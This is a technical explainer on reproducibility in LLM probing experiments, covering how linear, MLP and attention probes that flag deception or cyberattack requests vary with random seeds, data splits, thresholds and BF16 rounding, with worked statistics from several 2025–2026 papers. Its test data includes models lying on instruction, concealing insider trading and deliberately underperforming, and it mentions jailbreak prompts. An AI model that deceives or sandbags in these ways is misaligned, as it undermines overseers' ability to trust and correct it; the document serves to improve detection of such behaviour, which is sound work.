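# Reproducibility of LLM probing experiments: random seeds, numeric precision and hyperparameter selection

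## What a probing-based detector is and where its results can vary

A probing-based detector is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large language model (LLM) rather than the model's input or output text. Researchers build them to flag deception, hallucination (confidently made-up facts) or harmful requests. Running one adds only a small calculation, because the LLM computes its internal state anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe detectors for requests that seek help with cyberattacks, and say that their findings informed the detectors Google has deployed in Gemini.

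Papers usually summarize a detector in one or two numbers, which depend on many choices about data, layers, tokens, settings and thresholds. Two careful teams can make different choices, and even if they make the same ones, they can get different numbers because random draws and rounding enter at several points.

### Activations and probes

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. This vector is an ordered list of numbers, often several thousand long. An activation also carries information about earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of an answer can reflect the question, the instructions and the whole answer.

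A hypothetical detector flags deceptive answers using a language model with 32 layers, so a 50-token answer yields 1,600 activations, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. A classifier that takes one vector per answer needs a pooling rule to reduce them. The three options in this example are to keep the last token's activation, average the activations over the answer, or take the largest value of each of the 4,096 numbers across the answer.

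The classifier itself is the probe. The simplest common kind is logistic regression, which computes a score from an activation x and turns it into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

s = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, w·x is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. The value p serves as an estimated probability that the answer is deceptive. Training means finding the w and b that minimise

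L = −Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

over the training examples, where y is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one. The sum is the cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The last term is the L2 penalty: λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

The penalty matters because the invented detector has 4,097 numbers to fit and only 600 training examples. Some w will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels, and scaling up that w keeps lowering the cross-entropy. The penalty stops this growth and picks out one solution. A value of λ means little on its own because its effect depends on the scale of the activations and on whether the loss is a sum or an average. The Python library scikit-learn takes the inverse, C = 1/λ, so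 a setting of 10 means a strong penalty if it refers to λ and a weak one if it refers to C.

Other probes keep the scheme but change the function. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced mass-mean probing, which uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements as its direction. An MLP probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron). An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token instead of using a fixed pooling rule.

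### How researchers score a detector

Experimenters divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to fit w and b, and the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not fit, such as the layer, the pooling rule and λ. They should use the test set only to score the finished detector. The invented detector has 1,000 labelled responses, split 600/200/200, and half the responses in each set are deceptive. Its makers run a grid search over all 480 combinations of 32 layers, 3 pooling rules and 5 values of λ, and keep the configuration with the best validation score. That score tends to overstate the configuration's performance, an effect called selection optimism.

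The main metric is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. With 100 deceptive and 100 honest test responses, there are 10,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.96 means that the deceptive response scores higher in 9,600 of them. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

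AUROC is computed without a decision threshold, but a working detector needs one to classify each response. Safety papers therefore often also report the true-positive rate (also called recall) at 1% false positives, which is the share of positives the detector flags when the threshold is set so that it flags 1% of the negatives. In the invented test set, 1% of the honest responses is a single response, so the threshold, and with it the reported rate, depends on the second-highest honest score.

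A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive runs at a low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by LLM agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. At 2% false positives it flags 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% only 18.9%. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its primary metric because it studies whether activations separate truth from lies at all, and it leaves strict false-positive limits to later work. That is reasonable for a study of representations, but anyone who has to run the detector needs to know how much deception it catches at a fixed false-positive rate.

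### The pipeline, step by step

Building a detector starts with collecting and labeling text. To obtain deceptive responses, experimenters often instruct the model to lie and label each response by the instruction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this with four Gemma 3 models from Google and found that in 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples the model may have answered correctly anyway. He kept those examples, but another experimenter could reasonably drop them. The AUROC would not reveal the problem, since on the 4-billion-parameter model it was 0.998 for verified lies and 0.999 for the doubtful cases. This suggests, as Kumar acknowledges, that the probe may respond to the instruction to lie rather than to the lie itself.

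Labels in published datasets can also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to recheck part of Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying responses. The model disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" ones. Such a model also makes mistakes, so these labels are disputed rather than proven wrong, but a team that relabelled the data would train a different probe.

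Next the language model generates the responses. It normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so a second run produces different responses unless the random seed and the software both match. The responses also depend on the system prompt, the sampling temperature (how random the choice of token is) and the exact model version. Some teams avoid this variation by reusing another team's saved responses.

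The experimenter next decides which activations to save, a step called extraction. Kumar saves those at the last token of the response, at every layer. Cooney and colleagues' own probe uses a token outside the response. They ask the model afterwards whether it lied and save the activation at its yes-or-no answer. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and on negatives) varied little across three wordings of that question, at 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. It varied more for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, at 0.87, 0.73 and 0.78. Floating-point rounding adds a smaller variation at this step, since the number format and the batch size can alter the last digits of an activation.

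The split into training, validation and test sets is usually random, and a different draw changes both the probe and the data it is tested on. Results also depend on the rule for splitting the data. If the honest and deceptive answers to one question are divided between the training and test sets, the probe is tested on a question that was also in its training data. Kramár and colleagues use no prompt in more than one set, and they draw validation and test data from different distributions so that the threshold is not fitted to the test data.

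In the hyperparameter search that follows, two teams may search different grids, rank the configurations by different metrics or break ties differently. Kumar trains a probe at every layer and tries four values of C with three-fold cross-validation (training on two thirds of the data, scoring on the remaining third, and rotating). For his headline table he excludes the first 30% of layers to avoid traces of the system prompt. Under that rule, the best layer of the 4-billion-parameter model is 33 of 34. His bootstrap estimate, which comes from resampling the data many times and covers all layers, puts the peak at layer 6, with a 95% interval from 1 to 32. The choice of best layer is nearly arbitrary here because the scores are so tightly grouped near 1.

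For logistic regression, training the chosen probe is the step whose results vary least, because the penalised loss has a single minimum and any solver that runs long enough ends up very near it. MLP and attention probes start from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different probes.

Choosing the threshold is a late step that most papers describe only briefly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* computes recall at p = 0.5. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also uses 0.5 for its probes, but sets the threshold for rival methods to maximise Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Its accuracy table therefore compares methods under two rules, which if anything disadvantages the probes. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data, with false alarms weighted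 most heavily.

Results can also vary with the final scoring. *AgentDecept* calculates its false-positive rate over single neutral turns but its detection rate over whole trajectories, each of which is an agent's full sequence of actions. A team that calculated both over trajectories would report a different false-positive rate for the same probe.

### A real headline result and what stands behind it

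In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Later work on deception probes often returns to this result. The test data included dialogues in which the model plays a deceptive character, conceals insider trading or underperforms on purpose.

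Two later teams reran the probe. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did so to check their own code, and they spell out the settings:

- activations after layer 22, normalised with the statistics of the training data
- logistic regression with λ = 10
- training pairs that contrast honest with dishonest instructions, with true statements only
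- scores from every token of the response
- a threshold from 1,000 control responses from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers

On the role-playing dialogues, they obtained an AUROC of 0.963 and a true-positive rate of 86.7% at 1% false positives, which they counted as a match with the original. The 1% false-positive rate applies to Alpaca answers. The detector may flag more than 1% of the honest role-playing answers, which look quite different from Alpaca answers.

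Cooney and colleagues built the detector from its published description but could not reach the reported performance until they copied a detail of the released code. According to the description, the detector averages the token scores within each response, and the threshold is the value that 1% of control responses exceed. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled across all control responses. With the threshold set from response averages, the true-positive rate on the role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

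One possible mechanism is that short answers count for more when the threshold is set on whole answers than when it is set on pooled tokens. Suppose a control set holds 98 answers of 200 tokens with low scores and 2 answers of 5 tokens with high scores. The short answers supply 10 of the 19,610 tokens, about 0.05%, which is too few to raise the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens to their level. But they make up 2% of the answers, so a 1% limit on false alarms per answer raises the threshold to their level, and the detector misses more lies.

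This correction doesn't change the AUROC, which involves no threshold. The ranking result is therefore more reliable than the detection rate, for which 96%, 86.7% and 73.2% have all been published for nominally the same detector on the same dataset. The two reruns are hard to reconcile, because one team took 86.7% as a match, while the other gives the original figure as at least 96%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned, as Cooney and colleagues point out, that small changes such as the choice of layer could change recall greatly.

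### What counts as the same result

A result is repeatable if the same team gets the same number again, as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) uses the term in *Artifact Review and Badging*. It is reproducible if another team gets the number from the same materials, and replicable if another team reaches the same conclusion with new data or code. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes the last two in much the same way, using "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code and "replicability" for work with new data. Older computing papers may use these two terms the other way round, because ACM swapped its definitions in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains.

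On these definitions, Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% from the released code but not from the written method. As for replication, they applied this style of probe to other models and found a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 on models prompted to lie, but a result near chance on models they had trained to lie.

A team reproducing a detector has to decide what counts as the same result. The strictest standard is bitwise identity, where every activation, weight and score matches down to the last binary digit, which the team can check by comparing files. A looser standard is the same score within a tolerance, such as an AUROC within 0.005 of the published one. A third is the same verdict on each example. Bitwise identity guarantees the other two. Matching verdicts guarantee the same accuracy but not the same AUROC, because scores can change order without crossing the threshold.

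Two runs with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts on individual examples. Suppose two runs of the invented detector each classify 180 of the 200 test responses correctly, an accuracy of 90%. They agree on every response if they misclassify the same 20, but disagree on 40 if they have no errors in common. In the second case, the flip rate, which is the share of examples whose verdict differs between the runs, is 20%. For two runs with the same accuracy a, at or above one half, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2(1 − a). If the errors were independent, the expected flip rate here would be 18%. The rate for real runs is probably lower, since both tend to misclassify the same hard examples, but measuring it requires comparing their verdicts example by example.

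## Random seeds: what fixing one achieves and how much results vary between them

The random draws in a probing experiment come from a pseudorandom generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the random seed. The same generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so researchers fix the seed and expect the same score again. This often works for one team on one machine, and it helps with finding bugs, but it doesn't show what score another seed would have produced.

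### What a seed controls

In the invented detector, a seed can enter at six points:

| Random draw | What another seed changes |
|---|---|
| Sampling of responses | The text of the 1,000 responses, and so every activation |
| Data split | Which responses train the probe and which ones test it |
| Shuffling | The order in which training examples reach the optimiser |
| Probe initialisation | The weights from which training starts |
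| Dropout | Which parts of the probe training switches off at each step |
| Bootstrap resampling | The error bars around the score |

Sampling new responses takes the most compute because the language model has to run again. Training another small probe takes little compute once the activations are saved to disk, as Kramár and colleagues recommend for single-layer probes. The experiments below accordingly vary the split and the starting weights, but none of them measures how much a probe's score changes when the language model generates new responses.

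### When the starting weights matter

The penalised loss of logistic regression has a single minimum because it is strictly convex: halfway between any two settings of the weights, the loss is lower than the average of the losses at the two ends. If two different solutions were equally good and none were better, the point halfway between them would have a lower loss than either, which is a contradiction. To check that the loss has this shape, move the weights w in the direction v and the constant b by an amount c. The curvature of the loss along that line is

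Σ p(1 − p)(v·x + c)² + λ‖v‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples. The penalty term is positive whenever v is not zero. If v is zero, only b changes, and the sum reduces to c² Σ p(1 − p), which is also positive. The loss therefore curves upwards in every direction.

A solver never reaches the minimum exactly, but the penalty limits the error. If the solver stops where the gradient of the loss has length g, the weights lie within about g/λ of the best ones. The default solver in scikit-learn starts from zero and draws no random numbers, so its seed argument has no effect. A new seed can then change the probe only by changing the data, for example how it is split.

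This reasoning fails if training stops too early, and even a linear probe's results can then depend on the seed. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe by gradient descent on 12 public datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 9B and 100 seeds per dataset. The best seed beat the median seed by 0.014 AUROC on average, the largest gain of any architecture they tried. The gain for a standard attention probe was 0.007. The linear probe's median AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work on the same data. They blame training settings they had tuned for much larger probes.

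Without a penalty, part of the random starting weight vector can remain unchanged after training. The invented detector has 600 training activations of 4,096 numbers each. Every step of plain gradient descent changes w by a weighted sum of those 600 vectors, so the part of w at right angles to all of them keeps its starting values. That part spans at least 3,496 dimensions. It has no effect on the training scores, but a test activation usually has some component in those dimensions, so it adds a seed-dependent amount to the test score. An L2 penalty shrinks it towards zero.

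MLP and attention probes can end in different solutions even with a penalty. Swapping two hidden units of a trained MLP probe, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Halfway between the two sets of weights, the two units are identical and the probe usually fits worse, which could not happen if the loss were convex. The starting weights therefore influence which of the loss's many low points training reaches, and probes at different low points can classify the same input differently. In an attention probe, the starting weights also influence which tokens count early in training. Tokens with almost no weight contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so a token that starts with little weight by chance can stay that way.

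### Why the same seed can give different results

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but the result also depends on which part of the program uses which number. Suppose the code sets one global seed and then trains MLP probes at layers 1 to 32 in a loop. The starting weights at layer 17 depend on how many numbers the sixteen earlier probes used, so a second team that trains only layer 17 with the same seed gets different starting weights. Picking a few random examples to plot before training also changes the starting weights. Giving each task its own generator, with a seed computed from a main seed and the task's name, prevents this.

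Fixing the seed also may not reproduce a data split, because the seed picks positions in a list. If a second team sorts the responses differently, or drops one with a doubtful label, the same seed puts different responses in the test set. Publishing a list of the examples in each set avoids this problem.

Python's built-in hash() function can also make results differ between runs. Some code assigns examples to cross-validation folds by computing hash(question_id) % 5, so that all answers to one question land in the same fold. Since version 3.3, Python by default changes the hash of a text string every time it starts, and random.seed() does not prevent this. The folds look correct within one run, but in the next run about four in five questions move to another fold. Setting the environment variable PYTHONHASHSEED before Python starts fixes the values, but setting it inside the script is too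 late. Replacing hash() with a standard checksum such as SHA-256 gives the same folds on any machine.

Python's random module, NumPy and PyTorch keep separate generators, so seeding one leaves the others unseeded. This happened in the main runs of Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, which trained linear probes on 37 saved versions of the open model OLMo-2 1B to find out when the model acquires moral distinctions during its training. Those runs fix the split with seed 42 but never set PyTorch's seed, so nothing controls the probes' starting weights. Readers can see this gap only because the paper documents its seeds in such detail. In its table of seeds, the source of the starting weights is listed as "system entropy", which changes with every launch, but the text below the table describes the starting state as deterministic. PyTorch's normal behaviour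 matches the table. The probes also have no regularisation penalty and train for only 50 passes over the data, so their starting weights can influence the result. Reblitz-Richardson therefore expects reruns to match only within seed variation.

Seed variation affects one of the paper's results, the training step at which a probe's mean accuracy across the layers first reaches 0.70. The moral probe separates sentences whose moral status depends on context, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate someone. Four runs of this probe with different seeds reached the threshold at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. A probe for correct syntax, which has only one run, reached it at step 6,000. Reblitz-Richardson puts the moral probe before syntax because the average curve of its four runs crosses the threshold at step 5,000, but two of those runs crossed it after the syntax probe did.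 This doesn't affect the paper's main claim about moral representations, which is based on a separate transfer test.

Even with every seed set, rounding can still make two machines disagree, as the next section describes.

### Safe and risky uses of seeds

The best-known argument about seeds in language research comes from Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*. He treats the seed as a hyperparameter like any other and counts three uses of it as safe:

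- training with several seeds and keeping the model with the best validation score
- combining models from different seeds into an ensemble
- measuring how sensitive a method is to its seed

He considers it risky to fix a single seed for a whole paper. A fixed seed does not guarantee the same result, since TensorFlow has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on GPUs. Fixing the seed also leaves one hyperparameter untuned, so the score underestimates what the method can do. He also considers it risky to compare two methods by running each with many seeds and everything else fixed. An architecture can produce many models as its learning rate, regularisation and other settings vary, and changing only the seed samples a small and possibly unrepresentative subset of them.

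Bethard then searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language processing papers, for articles that mention both random seeds and neural networks. Of the 85 relevant papers, published between 2015 and 2021, he classified 48 as risky, 24 for each risky use, and 37 as safe. He found no improvement over the years. The count is rough because he classified the papers by himself and gave each a single category. It probably understates the use of single seeds, since the search missed papers that never mention a seed.

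A handful of probing papers from 2026 still mix safe and risky uses of seeds, though they are too few to give a new percentage. Reblitz-Richardson uses four split seeds for one probe and one for the other three probes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect whether a language model's answer is correct. They use three seeds for the probes but only seed 42 for the experiments that intervene on the language model. They also run paired t-tests across the three seeds to show that the probes beat measures based on the entropy of the model's output. All three seeds reuse the same questions, so these tests show that the advantage persists when the questions fall into different folds, but they provide little evidence about new questions.

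Bethard's advice needs two changes for probes. First, fixing the initialisation seed does no harm for a converged logistic regression, which has only one solution. Second, the advice to tune the seed can apply only to seeds that affect training, because tuning the seed of the split would mean searching for the test set on which the detector looks best. Bethard's count of papers does not cover this practice, because it excluded papers that used seeds only to select data.

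His warning about comparisons does still apply, for example to the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained by gradient descent. On the 12 public datasets, their attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, which is 0.161 above that linear probe but only 0.031 above logistic regression. Most of the apparent advantage came from training settings that suited the attention probe but not the linear probe. Running more seeds would not have revealed this, because every run would have used the same settings.

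### One hundred seeds per architecture

For their main experiment on cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues trained every probe architecture with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported its loss on the test data. The loss is a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Each training step used all the training examples, so there was no batch order to vary, and the seeds probably changed only the starting weights.

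To measure the gain from this selection, they compared the chosen seed with the seed that had the median validation loss. Across ten architectures, the chosen seed's test loss was lower by 0.008 on average, but the median reduction was 0.003. Two architectures account for most of the average, with reductions of 0.031 and 0.023. For another architecture, selection raised the test loss from 0.084 to 0.086.

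Changing the architecture made a larger difference than choosing a seed. Kramár and colleagues report a median-seed test loss of 0.025 for the best architecture and 0.064 for a linear probe with averaged scores. The gap of 0.039 is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed, and they conclude that researchers should search over architectures before spending much effort on seeds. Their detailed table gives the lowest median-seed loss as 0.027, which would reduce the gap to 0.037 but hardly affects the conclusion.

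The choice of the linear probe as the comparison matters more. Four architectures have median-seed losses between 0.027 and 0.031, so the differences among them are about the same size as the gain from selecting a seed. The advice is sound for a team that still uses a linear probe with averaged scores, but a team choosing among the better architectures has to account for seed variation, because a lucky seed could reverse the ranking.

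The same table shows that some seeds had much lower test losses than those chosen using validation data. Choosing the seed with the lowest test loss would have given an average reduction of 0.021, so validation achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. For one architecture, the median seed had a test loss of 0.038, the chosen seed 0.035 and the best seed 0.018. Part of the reason may be that the validation data contained only short prompts, while the test data also included long prompts, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help. The gap also somewhat overstates the possible improvement, because the lowest of 100 test losses partly reflects luck on that test set.

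They compare architectures with a "best-of-k" bootstrap, which repeats the whole selection procedure on resampled seeds:

1. Draw 100 seeds with replacement from the 100 trained probes of each architecture.
2. Keep the seed with the lowest validation loss in each draw.
3. Record which architecture's chosen seed has the lower test loss.
4. Repeat many times and count how often each architecture wins.

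Their preferred probe, which averages scores over short windows of tokens and takes the highest average, beat the linear baselines in every resample and a standard attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It had no clear advantage over the other leading designs, winning 51% of the time against an architecture found by AlphaEvolve (a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score) and 48% of the time against a variant of itself that combines token scores differently. They did not choose that variant, despite its lower headline test error (2.50% against 2.64%), because its results varied far more.

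The best-of-k bootstrap depends mostly on a few of the 100 seeds. The seed with the lowest validation loss appears in a resample with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and is selected whenever it appears. In about 95% of resamples, the selected seed is one of the three with the lowest validation losses. Kramár and colleagues recognise this problem when they calculate error bars, so they fit a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test losses and draw new pairs from it.

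Seed variation also affected a search in which AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 architectures. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early improvement came from lucky seeds. They reduced the problem by scoring each architecture with several seeds.

### Whether the best of 100 is a fair headline

The test score of the best of 100 seeds is a fair estimate for that one trained probe, because the test set was not used to choose it. A company deploying that probe needs this score, but it is a poor guide to what another team will get by training the architecture once. For the architecture with the largest gain, the reported test loss would be 0.045, while the median seed has a loss of 0.076, about 70% higher. Another team could therefore train the probe correctly and still conclude that it had failed to reproduce the result.

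Best-of-100 scores are misleading when the competing method gets fewer attempts, because the extra attempts give an advantage unrelated to the probe's design. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by giving every architecture in their main results table the same 100 seeds.

A paper that headlines a best-of-100 score should also report the number of seeds, the rule for choosing among them, and the median and spread of test scores across all seeds. It should count failed runs too. Kramár and colleagues remove these before calculating their error bars, which is reasonable for estimating how the selected probe varies, but another team that trains only once may get a failed run. The paper should also include the chosen probe's weights, since the seed number alone may not reproduce them on another machine.

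Averaging the scores of ten probes with different starting weights is often simpler than using the validation set to identify a good seed, and it reduces the variation from initialisation. Using ten probes instead of one usually adds negligible computation compared with running the language model.

### When the seed draws the split

The train-test split can matter much more than the starting weights, particularly in a small dataset. One informal experiment trained logistic-regression probes on the role-playing dialogues of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (84 honest and 203 deceptive). Each probe was evaluated on a single train-test split, and AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed. The held-out set contained only about 17 honest dialogues. Because logistic regression has one optimum, the seed presumably affected AUROC by changing which dialogues were held out.

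The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC, shows whether such a small sample could explain the range on its own. For an AUROC of A with n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, it is

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₀ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₀ the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. These terms are needed because the pairs compared in an AUROC are not independent. A single honest dialogue with an unusually high score puts many pairs in the wrong order.

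Seventeen honest dialogues are a fifth of the total, so the held-out set probably had about 41 deceptive ones. Five-fold cross-validation on the same task later gave an AUROC of 0.9365. With these values, Q₁ is 0.881, Q₀ is 0.906 and the standard error is 0.031. The observed range of 0.09 is about 2.9 standard errors wide. Chance alone would produce an average range of about 0.07 with five independent samples and about 0.095 with ten. Sample size is enough to explain the observed range if the experimenter tried more than a handful of seeds. With only three seeds, a range this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten.

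The calculation is approximate because the held-out sets came from the same 287 dialogues. They overlap, so they vary somewhat less than independent samples would, but training on different dialogues adds some variation.

The experimenter had set a pass mark of 0.94 before going on to further tests. With a single split, whether the probe passed would have depended on the seed. Cross-validation tests the probe on every dialogue once, which reduces the standard error to about 0.014. The result of 0.9365 missed the pass mark by a quarter of a standard error, which is too little to distinguish a pass from a failure.

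Larger datasets usually give smaller spreads. Cho and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on 11 language models, using datasets of 640 to 1,280 samples. Their three seeds controlled the train-test splits and how questions were assigned to folds. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of AUROC across the seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of the 11 models. Their main results table gives deviations of up to 0.04, probably because it shows the spread between folds, and each fold tests on only a fifth of the questions.

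The spread across seeds was about ten times larger for some probes when they were tested on a different dataset. The standard deviation was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, the two models with the least stable transfer scores. Cho and colleagues think this may reflect a mismatch between model and dataset. With three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.20 gives a standard error of 0.115 for the mean. The 95% interval is then the mean plus or minus 0.50, wide enough to include both a nearly useless probe and an excellent one. Training on several datasets instead of one raised Mistral-7B's average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets from 0.39 to 0.81. This is the largest gain in the paper's table, but this uncertainty affects it.

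A small spread between seeds on one dataset therefore doesn't show that the spread will be small on another. The directions a probe finds with different seeds can be nearly equivalent on its own dataset, while their remaining differences have a large effect on unfamiliar data.

### Separating the split from the initialisation

Many programs use one seed for everything, so a new seed changes both the data split and the starting weights. Reblitz-Richardson did this in three additional runs, and argues that the combined variation is what matters for checking whether a trend over training was real. But reducing the variation requires knowing where it comes from. More labelled data helps if the split is responsible, and an ensemble helps if the starting weights are.

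A crossed design answers this by training a probe for every combination of several splits and several initialisations. Suppose the makers of the invented detector train an MLP probe on three splits with three initialisations each and obtain these AUROCs:

| | Initialisation 1 | Initialisation 2 | Initialisation 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Split B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
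| Split C | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Within each row only the initialisation changes, and the variance is 0.0001, a standard deviation of 0.010. The three row means have a variance of 0.0004, but this includes a third of the initialisation variance. Subtracting that third leaves 0.00037 for the split, a standard deviation of 0.019. The split thus accounts for almost four fifths of the total variance, so the makers should collect more data before they try more initialisations. If they had changed both seeds together, they might have seen only the diagonal of the table, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.95. They could not have told from those three results which source matters, and in this case the results also understate the total spread.

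The column means, which average each initialisation over the splits, are 0.933, 0.940 and 0.947, and differences this small could easily be chance. Initialisation 3 is the best on splits A and C but not on B. When results vary like this, a "good seed" is good only for particular training data, and publishing it does not help a team with other data. In this respect a seed differs from other hyperparameters such as λ, since a good value of λ often works reasonably well on a similar dataset.

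Nine runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between seeds. Even with ten splits, the standard deviation between splits is uncertain by about a quarter. But the runs take little compute once the activations are on disk, so using ten splits and ten initialisations is practical for most probes.

The split variance in this example has two sources, because each new split changes both the training data and the test data. To measure the effect of the training data alone, researchers can set aside one test set and redraw only the training and validation sets from the remaining data. Differences between runs then no longer come from changes in the test set, though every score still depends on which examples that test set contains.

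### What a standard error across seeds leaves out

Papers often report a mean over several seeds with a standard error, such as 0.960 ± 0.003. If every run uses the same test set, this error bar is usually too small. An unusually easy test set raises the score of every run, so averaging the runs does not cancel the effect. With K initialisations and one test set, the variance of the mean is

σ²(test set) + σ²(initialisation) / K

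The standard error across seeds measures only the variation between seeds, not the error from testing on a limited number of responses. For ten MLP probes whose AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.010, it is 0.003. The Hanley–McNeil standard error, which estimates the error from the limited test set, is 0.014 for an AUROC of 0.96 on 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses. Combining the two gives about 0.015, nearly five times the standard error across seeds. Using a hundred seeds would reduce the standard error across seeds to 0.001, but the combined error would still be about 0.014.

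Kramár and colleagues state that the error bars on their probes cover only the choice of seed. In the same chart, the error bars on the language models they use as rival classifiers cover only test-set sampling, because those models run once with no random draws. Given the size of their test sets, they judge seed choice to be the larger source of uncertainty for probes. But some parts of the test data produce few errors. Their preferred probe raised a false alarm on 10 of 812 long, harmless prompts (1.23%), and another sample of the same size could plausibly have produced 5 or 15.

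Cho and colleagues used 617 held-out questions and a single seed in their experiments that intervene on the language model. That many questions keeps the sampling error moderate, but results from one seed cannot show how much the effect would change if the probe were trained on a different split.

A bootstrap can account for variation from both the seed and the test examples by randomly picking one seed's probe and resampling the test examples in each round. Responses to the same question should be resampled together because they are not independent. A comparison of two detectors should use the same resampled examples for both, so that neither benefits from an easier sample. If the reported result is the best of 100 seeds, each round also has to repeat the selection of the best seed on validation data.

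## How BF16 rounding and batch size change a model's activations

Even with every seed fixed, a language model can compute slightly different activations for the same text. Computers round the results of most calculations because they store only a limited number of digits, and the rounding error in a sum depends on the order in which its terms are added. The batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs can all change that order.

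### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary. Its bits hold a sign s, an exponent e and a fraction f, and an ordinary number has the value

(−1)^s × (1 + f / 2^m) × 2^(e − bias)

Here m is the number of fraction bits, f is a whole number from 0 to 2^m − 1, and the bias is a constant that allows negative powers. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give smaller steps between neighbouring values.

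| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Step just above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²³, about 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁷, about 0.0078 |

BF16 is FP32 without the last 16 fraction bits. It takes half the memory and keeps the same range, so it has become the usual format for running LLMs. FP16 has steps eight times finer than BF16, but its range is smaller, so large numbers overflow to infinity. Overflow seems to be rare in practice. Zhu, Thai and colleagues found no value above 1,024 in their tests (*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, 2026).

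The gap between adjacent BF16 values doubles at each power of two. It is 0.0078 for values between 1 and 2 but 0.5 for values between 64 and 128, so an activation of 100.2 rounds to 100. The rounding error is at most about 0.4% of the number.

### Why the order of addition matters

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the problem with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. BF16 has no value between 1.0 and 1.0078125, so a result in that gap rounds to whichever end is nearer. The midpoint is 1.00390625. Adding the two small numbers first gives

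0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043

1.0 + 0.0043 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives

1.0 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0

1.0 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds to 1.0

The second order rounds away both small numbers, and adding 0.0016 a thousand more times would still leave the total at 1.0. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). More precise formats reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. FP16 gives 1.0039 in one order and 1.0049 in the other. FP32 gives the same result in both orders for these three numbers, but not for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

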